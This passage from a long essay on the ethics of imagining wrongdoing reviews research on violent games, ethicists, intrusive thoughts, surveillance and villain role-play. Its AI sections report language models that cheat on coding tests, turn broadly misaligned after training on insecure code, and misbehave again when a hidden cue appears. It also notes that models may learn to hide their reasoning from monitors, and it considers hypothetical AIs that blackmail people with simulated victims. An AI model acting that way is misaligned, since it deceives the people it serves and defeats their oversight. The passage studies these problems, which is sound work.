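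Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059 between violent play and aggression, so differences in violent play were associated with about a third of one percent of the variation in aggression. In the best-designed studies the correlation was 0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. It was also weaker in studies that followed players for longer, when it should have been stronger if the damage built up with practice.

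Prescott and colleagues concluded that violent games increase aggression, while Drummond and colleagues had similar numbers but thought the effect was too small to matter. Both claims could be true, but neither analysis establishes cause, because teenagers who are already aggressive may prefer violent games.

Simone Kühn and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem by randomly assigning adults to play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* or the peaceful game *The Sims 3* every day for two months, or to play no game. They found no significant changes in aggression or empathy. With fewer than a hundred participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

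Players get better at the game, but the studies suggest that hardly any of this practice carries over into how they treat people, perhaps because the figures on the screen are plainly not people and the player has no quarrel with them. The game's designers also decide what happens next, whereas someone who fantasizes about harming a colleague chooses the victim and every detail. The results may therefore be a poor guide to such private fantasies.

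### How ethics professors behave

Moral philosophers spend much of their working lives studying arguments for terrible acts. If considering such arguments corrupted people, ethics professors should behave worse than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared American ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about everyday matters such as voting, eating meat, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some questions they also checked what people actually did, for example by looking up voting records or sending emails that appeared to come from students.

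The ethicists behaved about as well as everyone else. They often held stricter opinions, especially about meat. About 60% thought it wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of those professors. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better in most respects, although they did report eating less meat.

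An earlier, less reassuring study, Schwitzgebel (2009), found that specialist ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Nobody knows who took them, or whether the borrowers forgot to return them.

These studies provide some evidence that years of thinking carefully about hypothetical wrongdoing do not ruin a person's everyday conduct. It is still possible that ethics attracts unusually conscientious people and that the work then makes them slightly worse. The studies also provide no evidence about conduct in an emergency, when a professor who has defended killing one person to save five might have to make that choice.

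Arguments can change behaviour, however. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) had some university students study the case against eating meat and others study the case for giving to charity. Meat then fell from 52% to 45% of the first group's campus food purchases but stayed at 52% of the second group's. This is good if the argument is sound, but a persuasive argument for something cruel might also change behaviour. The danger would then come from accepting the conclusion, and a teacher can reduce it by presenting the best objections.

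### The cost of treating thoughts as deeds

People also think of terrible things without meaning to. For *Part 1—you can run but you can't hide* (2014), Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues interviewed 777 students in 13 countries on six continents. Of these students, 93.6% had had at least one unwanted intrusive thought in the previous three months. Doubts, such as whether they had locked the door, were the most common. Repugnant thoughts about sex or blasphemy were the least common, though some students may have been too embarrassed to mention them.

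Obsessive-compulsive disorder involves distressing intrusions and the rituals people use to relieve them. *Part 3 a question of perspective* (2014), a companion study of 554 people in 11 countries, supported the idea that ordinary intrusions and obsessions differ in degree, not in kind. Most psychological theories of the disorder hold that an intrusion does little harm unless the person misinterprets it. A new mother who suddenly pictures dropping her baby may shrug it off. But if she concludes that she secretly wants to, she may start avoiding the stairs and then the baby.

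Roz Shafran, Dana Thordarson and Stanley Rachman (1996) developed a questionnaire to measure one such misinterpretation, which they called thought-action fusion. In its moral form, a person believes that thinking something bad is nearly as wrong as doing it. In its likelihood form, a person believes that thinking about an event makes it more likely, for example that picturing a friend's car crash puts the friend in danger. The mother could have either form or both.

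Rachman and colleagues (1996) asked people prone to thought-action fusion to write a sentence saying they hoped a friend or relative would be in a car accident. This made them anxious and guilty, and many wanted to cancel the sentence, for instance by tearing up the paper. Some did so immediately, while others had to wait two minutes. By the end of the wait, both groups felt better by about the same amount. The urge to cancel resembles the moral cleansing that Tetlock predicted, and the result suggests that much of the discomfort passes by itself.

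Eric Rassin and colleagues (1999) tested whether a belief in the power of thoughts can produce intrusions. They attached 45 people to electrical equipment that supposedly detected the word "apple" in their minds. They told 19 of them that each such thought would give another person an electric shock, which they could interrupt by pressing a button. These 19 thought of apples more often than the others, felt worse, and tried harder not to think of them. Everyone believed the machine could detect the word, so the difference came from the supposed harm.

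However, believing that thoughts can be sins doesn't make a person ill. Jedidiah Siev, Dianne Chambless and Jonathan Huppert (2010) found more moral thought-action fusion among Christians than among Jews, as the verdicts on Mr. B. would suggest, but it was associated with obsessive symptoms only among the Jewish participants. Siev and colleagues suggest that the belief indicates a problem mainly when a person's community doesn't share it. A Protestant who disapproves of lustful thoughts may have learned from the same tradition how to confess them and move on.

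Still, a rule against thinking about a subject makes some people preoccupied with it. Anyone who teaches that thoughts are sins should count their distress as a harm of the teaching. The people most likely to suffer this way find the acts abhorrent, which is why the thoughts torment them and why they are the least likely to act on them.

### Training language models on bad behaviour

Researchers can make a language model practise wrongdoing thousands of times and see what else changes, an experiment no ethics board would allow on a person. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. On eight questions that showed the effect well, about a fifth of its answers were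 disturbing. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version on the same flawed code, but with users who requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That version showed almost no spread. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this observation into a method by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad examples during training and removing it afterwards. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer disturbing answers to other questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model less. A second 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method works better when the instruction brings out more of the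 bad behaviour before training.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method on its own models, including Claude Opus 4.6. But the protection is incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) returned to the models that had learned to write insecure code for teaching. When they asked unrelated questions with an added note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the GPT-4.1 version's answers were misaligned. In models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction, even an innocent request to be truthful could bring the misconduct back. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also reports that inoculation only partly and inconsistently reduced cheating on coding tests.

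Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented word that users cannot type. In one test, this cut the rate of misaligned answers to the typed English instruction from 32% to 0.1%. They concluded that their method hides the bad behaviour without deleting it. The method failed for flattery and harassment.

Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable prevents wider misconduct better than teaching it a general lesson beforehand that wrongdoing is acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on coding tests that they could pass by cheating. An instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method known as inoculation, prevented wider misconduct. Other models were first trained on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. These models described cheating favourably, but after learning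 to cheat they scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had more success with documents that confined bad behaviour to a special, named setting, but their method did no better than ordinary inoculation and did not work reliably in models of other sizes.

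An inoculated model differs from a crime novelist, who imagines murder for a purpose and remains kind, because training is a poor match for a passing thought. Training changes a model's weights, the large set of numbers its behaviour depends on. Asking a finished model to write a murderer's speech leaves the weights unchanged, and the next conversation starts from the same state. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that after harmful training, models gave more harmful answers to questions that resembled the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern.

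People have no such clear division between thinking and training, because every experience can change the brain a little. Repeated rehearsal resembles training more than a single thought does, since it can also leave a lasting change that depends on how often a person does it. But the models in these experiments were writing bad code and cheating on tests, which is more like defrauding customers than imagining it. Training on descriptions of bad conduct is closer to reading about it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding text about misbehaving AI to a model's original training raised misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on one set of questions, while adding text about well-behaved AI cut them to 9%.

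The damage may also be easier to suppress than to remove. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misconduct that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 harmless examples, but it still misbehaved in 0.41% of answers when asked to reply in the format of a coding task. Nobody has tested people in this way, so it would be rash to infer that a reformed fantasist has the same weakness.

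### From supposing to rehearsing

Robert could take several attitudes to Johnny's death, and the evidence covers some much better than others. If he only supposes it in a seminar, the best comparison is with the ethics professors, who seem no worse for doing the same. If the idea comes to him unbidden, as such ideas do to nearly everyone, he is more likely to suffer from what he believes about the thought than from the thought itself.

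Much less is known about fantasy. Surveys show that violent fantasies are common, but they rarely distinguish people who enjoy imagining a scene they would hate to see come true from people who wish they could bring it about. That difference was important in the debate about the ethics of fantasy. The game studies are closest to the first case and Bushman's punching bag experiment is closest to the second, so there is some reason to think a real grievance is more dangerous than violent content. If Robert resents Johnny's parents and spends every evening imagining how he will make them sorry, he has more reason to worry than if he writes many novels about murderous hospital directors.

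None of these studies examined people who were actually considering committing a serious wrong or planning one. To find out whether mentally rehearsing attacks for months makes people violent, researchers would have to assign some participants to rehearse attacks on people they hate, and no ethics board should allow that. Researchers could more easily help people who already have such fantasies give them up, then check whether they become less violent.

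## What observation and penalties do to exploration

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. The surveillance had gone on for years and only the publicity was new, so researchers had something like an experiment. They could compare how people behaved before and after learning that someone might be watching what they looked up.

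### Reading, searching and writing under surveillance

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Some of the subjects, such as "car bomb" and "dirty bomb", might well make a reader nervous, though "Nigeria" and "pirates" probably wouldn't. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and even "improvised explosive device", the subject they were most likely to avoid, averaged only 3.46.

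He then fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the revelations and another to those afterwards, using this model:

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁ · (months since the start) + β₂ · (1 after the revelations, otherwise 0) + β₃ · (months since the revelations) + error

*Y*ₜ is the total number of views in month *t*, and β₁ is the monthly growth before June 2013. If surveillance put readers off, views should drop suddenly, making β₂ negative. If more and more readers stayed away, β₃ should be negative too.

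Penney left the article on Hamas out of most of the analysis because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its views in November 2012 and July 2014. Views of the other 47 articles immediately fell by 693,617, or about 24%. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month, and then shrank by about 26,000 a month. When the Hamas article is included, the sudden drop remains but the change in growth is no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving that article out.

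Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that month, so Penney compared the terrorism articles with others:

| Articles | Drop in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% |
| The 30 of these that people rated most sensitive | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

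Penney treats the 19% drop as statistically insignificant, although his table gives it a *p*-value of 0.010. Once he corrects for the tendency of each month's figures to resemble the previous month's, the drop does shrink to 7% and lose its significance. The drop for the 30 sensitive articles stays at about 25% after the same correction.

The 30 sensitive articles present a bigger problem. If fear kept readers away, the most alarming articles should have lost far more readers than the tame ones. Penney's figures imply that the remaining articles, mostly on subjects such as Nigeria and nationalism, lost about 23%. Something other than fear may therefore have contributed. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, and some of the later decline could be a return to normal.

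Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), studied Google searches in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. They took 282 search terms from the same government department's keywords, Google's most popular searches, and a list of embarrassing subjects they collected at a business incubator. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term, partly on whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend. After the revelations, Google's index of search volume fell by about 10% for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government.

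In the United States, these were the main searches that declined. Americans apparently kept looking up things that would embarrass them if their friends found out. This supports the surveillance explanation, because a general loss of interest in awkward subjects should have reduced both kinds of search. In the other countries, people also made fewer embarrassing searches.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Penney, citing the same research, puts the fall at 5%. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat about an early version of the research, calls the change small but definite. It says the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words is a wild exaggeration. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, searches returned to their normal pace after a few months. Some people may also have switched to other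 search engines. DuckDuckGo, which promises privacy, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, but people with something to hide were presumably the most likely to switch.

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Tucker (2021) still concludes from research after the Snowden leaks that surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect on searches and Wikipedia use. The effect is probably real, but these two studies don't establish how large it is or how long it lasts.

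Writers gave more direct testimony in PEN America's *Chilling Effects* (2013), which surveyed more than 520 American writers that October. PEN America's *Government Spying Causing American Writers to Self-Censor* reports that 85% were worried about government surveillance. Sixteen percent said they avoided writing about controversial topics because of it, and another 11% had seriously considered doing so. Authors Guild's *The Big Chill* lists some of the subjects, including military affairs, drug policy, mass imprisonment, pornography and criticism of the American government. PEN (2015) later surveyed writers internationally and reported that self-censorship in democracies was approaching the level in undemocratic countries.

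These writers belonged to an organisation that campaigns for free expression, so they were probably more worried than most. Nobody had asked them the same questions before the leaks, and a writer who says surveillance made her drop a subject may have had other reasons. Nearly three quarters had neither avoided a topic nor seriously considered doing so. Still, the survey is more relevant to moral exploration than the other two studies, because several of the subjects writers avoided are moral ones, such as how a country treats its prisoners.

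Penney measured reading, Marthews and Tucker measured searching, and PEN America asked about writing, but none of them measured thought. Someone who decides not to open the article on car bombs may think about car bombs as much as before, or even more, as happened with the people who believed that thinking of apples would give someone a shock. A novelist who drops a subject has often thought about it for months. But people rely on what others have written to think through difficult questions, so if she never publishes, her readers have less to draw on. The revelations may also have had this effect without any punishment, since Penney knew of little evidence that anyone had got into trouble for reading Wikipedia.

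### Language models that play villains

Besides monitoring language models, developers score their answers during training and adjust the models' weights to make low-scoring answers less likely. They have good reason to discourage bad conduct, because it can spread, as when a model trained to write insecure code starts praising Nazis. But penalizing deceit might also make a model worse at writing about deceitful people.

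Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this by asking models to act the parts of characters from fiction. They put each character on a four-level moral scale and chose 800 for the test, 200 from each level, in 325 scenes. Each model received a description of the character and the scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other language models then listed every lapse from character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

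*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *D*ₘ is the worst single lapse and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times and has two lapses of severity 4 scores 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5, or 2.1. These were the averages across all the models:

| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
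| 2 | Good people with flaws or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first and manipulate others | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, who set out to cause harm, such as the boy king Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Most of the decline comes between the flawed heroes and the egoists. Going from selfishness to outright malice makes little further difference, so the models' difficulty seems to begin with selfish characters. Addressing the model as the character rather than as an actor playing one made no real difference, and letting models reason before they answered didn't help either.

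In one scene, Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, tries to talk and seduce her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villains, wrote a tense battle of wits in which she smiles and probes for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an arrogant fool and he threatens to send her back in pieces. The raters deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's. Yi and colleagues say that models often replace subtle malice with crude aggression, but this scene is their only detailed example, and they don't report how often it happens.

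They also found that models lost more points on characters with negative traits (3.41 on average) than on those with positive traits (3.16). Hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains had some of the highest penalties, which Yi and colleagues attribute to a conflict with training in honesty and helpfulness. However, loyal villains had a higher penalty than any of these (3.74), and even loyal moral paragons (3.43) had a higher one than manipulative villains (3.39). No developer trains a model to avoid loyalty, so perhaps loyalty and deceit are both hard to write because they involve relationships that a character has to maintain over a whole scene.

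### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they tested finished models that differ in many ways and didn't measure how much safety training each had received. The Claude models, which have a reputation for caution, did worse with villains than their general ability would suggest. Claude Opus 4.1 came sixteenth of 18, but DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Max came below it. Another possible explanation is that models have seen fewer villains, who made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection from which the researchers drew their test.

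A better test is to follow one model through its training. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, did this with OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers release versions from several stages. They compared it before and after preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that judges prefer. Each scene had three characters, and these were the scores for fidelity to the characters:

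| Stage of training | Mostly moral casts | Mostly immoral casts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |
| After further training on tasks such as maths and coding | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 |

Before preference training, the gap was small enough for chance to explain it. Afterwards, the model was slightly better at playing moral characters and about half as good at playing immoral ones. This is good evidence that preference training caused most of the loss of fidelity in this model. But the judges' preferences cover helpfulness and clarity as well as safety, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the loss. Preference training also doesn't explain the whole gap on a broader score, which includes how human the characters seem and how good the story is. On that score, immoral casts were already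 4.53 points behind before preference training and 7.63 points behind after it.

Jun and colleagues also had another model rewrite moral characters as immoral ones, and performances became much worse. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the broader score fell from 44.8 to 24.9. They take this to confirm that immorality causes the difficulty, but characters who were immoral from the start scored 35.6, so much of the fall probably came from the rewriting. The comparison between stages of OLMo's training is more convincing.

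The models could still write better villains than they normally did. Jun and colleagues gave a model the full description of an immoral character and, separately, a version without the wicked goals and values. At each step, they compared the model's two sets of predictions for the next word and exaggerated the difference. This raised the fidelity of Qwen3-8B's immoral casts from 6.39 to 14.38, about level with its moral ones, without any retraining. A safety filter flagged 0.7% of the immoral characters' lines, up from 0.3%. Preference training may therefore discourage models from writing convincing villains without removing their ability to do so.

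A model playing a villain also has to make the choices the villain would make. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a character's values conflicted with ordinary morality. Twelve of the models went against the character's values in most of their choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed those values in 13% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 25% and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Making the dilemmas harder changed the results little.

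Some of these choices might be good acting, however. In one scenario, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor breach and delay an urgent shipment. A model had generated the characters' supposed values to oppose the moral option, but an officer who reports the breach anyway could well be in character. The study is therefore better evidence of which way models lean than of a failure of imagination.

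The problem persists in newer models, according to *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (November 2026). It tested how models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, answer surveys about motives when they take on a persona. Answering surveys is a much narrower task than writing fiction, so a model might choose the wrong answer for a malicious person and still write him well.

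A blunted villain matters more for moral exploration than a badly filled-in survey. Readers can learn from Raskolnikov because they can follow how he deceives himself, but they learn little about manipulation from a queen who only shouts insults. A model penalized for bad thoughts in its written reasoning may also learn to hide them and misbehave anyway.

### What developers leave open

AI developers don't intend to stop their models from writing villains. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists refusing to engage with fiction or hypotheticals among the faults of an overcautious assistant. If a novelist wants a realistic crime, Claude should weigh the story's value against the chance that someone will use the details to do harm. OpenAI takes a similar position in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. With some firm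 exceptions, the Spec rules out no topic, and it allows gore in creative work that would be out of place elsewhere.

Both companies also have rules that apply even in fiction. They forbid sexual content involving children, and they don't allow a model to give real help with weapons of mass killing, even in a character's voice. A villain can explain why he wants to poison a city but can't give working instructions for making the poison, because for a system that acts largely by producing text, writing out a working recipe for nerve gas already helps someone make it.

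Anthropic also says that Claude may grant that an argument for crossing one of its absolute limits is interesting and plausible, and still decline to act on it. More generally, Anthropic wants Claude to be free to reach controversial conclusions in ethical inquiry while behaving conventionally. Much like a sensible version of Anscombe's view, this rules out the act but still allows the argument to be considered. Anthropic's approach is more generous than Anscombe's own, because Claude doesn't have to assume that the argument contains a mistake.

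However, Anthropic also tells Claude that if a conclusion seriously conflicts with values most people share, that is a strong sign its reasoning has gone wrong. This advice, like Leon Kass's trust in repugnance, would have counted against Bentham as well as Hoche. The advice is easier to defend for a system that talks to millions of people, because a mistake in its reasoning could affect all of them at once.

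The Model Spec focuses more on the user's inquiry than on the model's own. OpenAI wants its models to help people explore a question without steering them, and it treats refusing to discuss a permissible subject as pushing an agenda. So a student who asks for the best case that Robert was right to let Johnny die should get it.

A model can follow its developer's rules, comply with the request and still argue the case weakly, just as a model that took the role of Maeve turned her into a bully. The student would notice a refusal and could look elsewhere, but she might mistake a weak argument for the best one available and conclude that the question was easy. Developers could check for this by asking people who sincerely hold an unpopular view whether the model defends it as well as they would.

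## How thought monitoring could narrow the moral imagination of digital persons

Americans who stopped looking up car bombs after the Snowden leaks could still think about them in private, but a digital person under thought monitoring would not have that privacy. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as "largely hypothetical" for now, and the dangers that might lead people to monitor them are hypothetical too. People can only infer how such a mind would behave when watched.

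### Why anyone would read a digital mind

Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, a digital person running a thousand times faster than a human brain could do nearly three years of thinking in a day. It could also copy itself. Human conspirators have to find one another, talk and buy things, which gives the police a chance to catch them. A digital person could recruit ten thousand copies of itself that already agree with it and rehearse an attack on a power grid until nothing was left to decide, so the attack might be the first outward sign of the plan.

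Human law generally waits for an outward step, but that could be reckless if an AI can form a plan in one second and carry it out in the next. Bostrom and Shulman think that freedom of thought needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires. They also think that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They offer both ideas very tentatively, but anyone who rejects them has to explain how else to stop such a plan.

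A digital person might also do terrible harm without acting on the outside world, leaving no outward step to wait for.

### When a thought has a victim

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called this kind of harm mind crime. A reading group's guide to the book, *Superintelligence 12*, gives the example of an AI that simulates human beings to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI could also use simulated people for blackmail by threatening to hurt them.

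Most defences of free thought assume that a thought by itself harms nobody. George Sher could dismiss the figures that humans imagine as shadows, but a digital person who imagines a prisoner in enough detail may create a real person who could be harmed.

The same reasoning underlies brain emulation. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) explains that emulation would copy the functions of a nervous system into software. If a faithful enough copy of a brain can suffer on a computer, so can a copy that runs inside another mind on that computer. Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his view that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail has the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. Aquinas might have agreed with this view of the person doing the pinching, but the mouse itself is wronged only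 if it feels something.

A victim imagined by a digital person might feel nothing. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) summarises Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of the brain. If it does, victims imagined on an ordinary computer would not suffer. But an emulated philosopher on the same computer would not be conscious either, and there would be much less reason to worry about her freedom of thought. Anyone who takes digital persons seriously therefore probably has to take mindcrime seriously too.

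A defender of Sher could accept all this and still say that no thought is forbidden. Creating someone and then hurting them is an act, even if it happens inside a mind, just as keeping a prisoner in a cellar is not a private matter merely because the cellar is in someone's home. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out monitoring. Bostrom and Shulman compare the problem to child abuse, because digital minds could be helpless and invisible inside a private computer. They suggest that some equivalent of child protection services may have to monitor harms entirely within an AI's private thought.

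A thinker might harm someone within its own mind without knowing it. Bostrom and Shulman would let contented digital actors play suffering characters, as human actors do. They make an exception for a kind of method acting in which the actor's mind generates a model of the character, and the model suffers while the actor feels fine. Such an actor could look inward, find no distress and sincerely report that nobody had been hurt.

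### How much detail moral exploration needs

People can imagine characters vividly without creating anyone who can be harmed. In *'I've learned I need to treat my characters like people'*, Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues surveyed 181 writers invited to the Edinburgh International Book Festival. They found that 63% said they heard their characters' voices, and 56% said they saw them or sensed them in some other way. Only 12% of the invited guests took part, and writers whose characters talk to them may have been more likely to reply. Very few said the voices were like those of people in the room, and one writer who sees characters' bodies hardly ever sees a complete face. Nobody supposes that these characters suffer when they are murdered, and the absence of real suffering doesn't seem to make the novels worse.

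Much moral exploration needs even less detail. The story of the surgeon with five dying patients requires a healthy young man with the right blood type, but not a description of how his fear feels to him. *Crime and Punishment* requires a Lizaveta whom readers can pity, and Dostoevsky created her with only written words.

A few moral questions may require more than ordinary thought. Suppose a digital philosopher wants to know whether solitary confinement is torture for a mind that runs a thousand times faster than its jailers. She could simulate a prisoner to find out, but that might mean torturing somebody. For similar reasons, scientists usually need a committee's approval before they experiment on animals. The philosopher could reasonably seek approval too, or she could ask a digital person who had been through such confinement.

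A monitor that guarded against mindcrime would therefore have to look for victims, and the subject of a thought would be a poor clue to whether there were any. Someone who simulates a beloved grandfather in full detail for a short conversation and then deletes him may have done something much worse than someone who imagines a massacre in rough outline.

Nobody yet knows how to look for victims reliably. *The Pain Axis* (2026) studied a pattern inside language models that is associated with pain, but could not determine whether it belonged to the model, its usual assistant persona or whatever character was speaking. When the researchers assigned characters to models, some only repeated "I am Maria", which doesn't mean they had become Maria. The researchers drew no conclusion from those tests.

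Philosophers also disagree about whether the characters who emerge in conversations with a language model could have minds of their own. Keeling and Street argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that these characters can, even when several models take turns producing their words. Their opponents call the characters an illusion. Even if Keeling and Street are right, a character with a mind in their sense may not be able to suffer.

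Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has proposed a cautious test for such cases. It would sort programs into those that are definitely not persons and those that might be. A digital person whose imaginings fell into the second group could be asked to imagine less precisely. This would restrict her, but she could still think about any subject and reach any conclusion.

### A thousand alarms for one plan

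Finding people who are planning a murder is a different problem, because a philosopher can imagine the same killing in the same detail. A monitor could look for other signs, such as whether the thinker connects the idea to a real person's whereabouts or to her own schedule. An inspector with full access to a digital mind might see such connections more clearly than a detective can with a human suspect. But inquirers also ask practical questions, since whether a killing would be justified can depend on whether it would achieve its purpose.

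Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose digital persons have 10 million episodes of detailed thought about killing, and 100 of those episodes are real planning. A detector that catches 99% of the planning and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 real plans and about 100,000 innocent episodes, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be real.

These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever planning is rare. The table shows how the results change if the detector makes fewer false alarms and still catches 99 of the 100 plans:

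| False-alarm rate | Innocent episodes flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | about half |

Passing every flagged episode to another detector might help, but the detectors' errors would probably not be independent. If they were, and each detector wrongly flagged 1% of innocent episodes, three in a row would leave 97 real plans and about 10 false alarms. But if one detector wrongly flags an argument for assassination as a plan, the next is likely to flag it too.

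Monitoring could still be justified. If each real plan would kill thousands, checking a thousand innocent episodes to find one could be worthwhile, as long as the check was quick and had no further consequences. But punishing people because of a flag would be indefensible at every rate in the table, since even in the last row half of the people flagged would be innocent.

The false alarms would also fall mainly on people who often think about killing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an innocent philosopher with 300 such episodes a year could expect three flags and would have only about a 5% chance of getting none. Her real risk might be higher, because the 1% could be an average of a rate near zero for people with brief, horrified thoughts and a much higher rate for people who think the matter through.

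Participants in the hospital experiment thought worse of Robert for deliberating at length, even when he saved the boy. A human reviewer with access to a philosopher's thoughts could see how long she spent on the case for killing, and might likewise hold it against her even though she eventually rejected it. A detector trained on such reviewers' verdicts would probably acquire the same bias. A digital person who wanted a clean record would then do best to reject every repugnant idea immediately, whether or not it deserved rejection.

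An operator could reduce the false alarms by copying the suspect, giving the copy a chance to kill someone, and watching what she did. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses. The copy would be a digital person too. The operator would have created her to deceive her, and would probably delete her afterwards, which might be murder.

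### Ruth's question

Suppose an emulated philosopher called Ruth often makes copies of herself to share an afternoon's work. Her society counts deleting a copy as murder, and most people find it obscene to ask about exceptions. Ruth wonders whether a copy that has existed for an hour may agree to be deleted. The copy might lose its whole future, or Ruth might lose only an hour of memories, as some patients do after an anaesthetic. Her society may be punishing people for something harmless, but if deletion is murder, a mistaken exception could kill an enormous number of people.

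If a monitor flagged every detailed thought about killing, and people with many flags got less computing time, Ruth might never begin studying the subject. She could write about promises instead. Nobody would notice the loss, because nobody would have seen the work. The idea might still bother her, as thoughts of apples bothered the people who feared that those thoughts would give someone a shock, and she might keep collecting flags for it without ever examining it.

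Or Ruth might begin and then stop. Suppose she writes out the best argument for allowing deletion and can't immediately answer it. A reviewer would be most alarmed at this point, seeing long, sympathetic thought about killing. But an inquirer often finds the best objection only after taking the argument seriously for a while. If Ruth stops here to protect her record, she may remain half convinced by an argument she would have refuted with another hour of thought.

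An operator could also stop Ruth by erasing her thoughts, which human censors could not do when they burned books and imprisoned authors. Sandberg, in a passage Chomanski quotes, points out that anybody with access to the system running an emulation can erase or change its mental states. The operator might restore Ruth to a version saved on Tuesday, and she would not know that she had thought of anything on Wednesday.

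Ruth could keep thinking about deletion and stay out of trouble by imagining only defenders of it whom everyone already condemns. She might invent a factory owner who deletes exhausted copies by the thousand and laughs about it. Language models do something similar when they turn a subtle schemer into a shouting bully. Imagining the factory owner raises no alarm, since Ruth plainly disapproves of him. But she never imagines a kind and scrupulous person who thinks a copy may consent to its own end, so she never learns what such a person would say. She may sincerely believe she has considered the view and found it monstrous.

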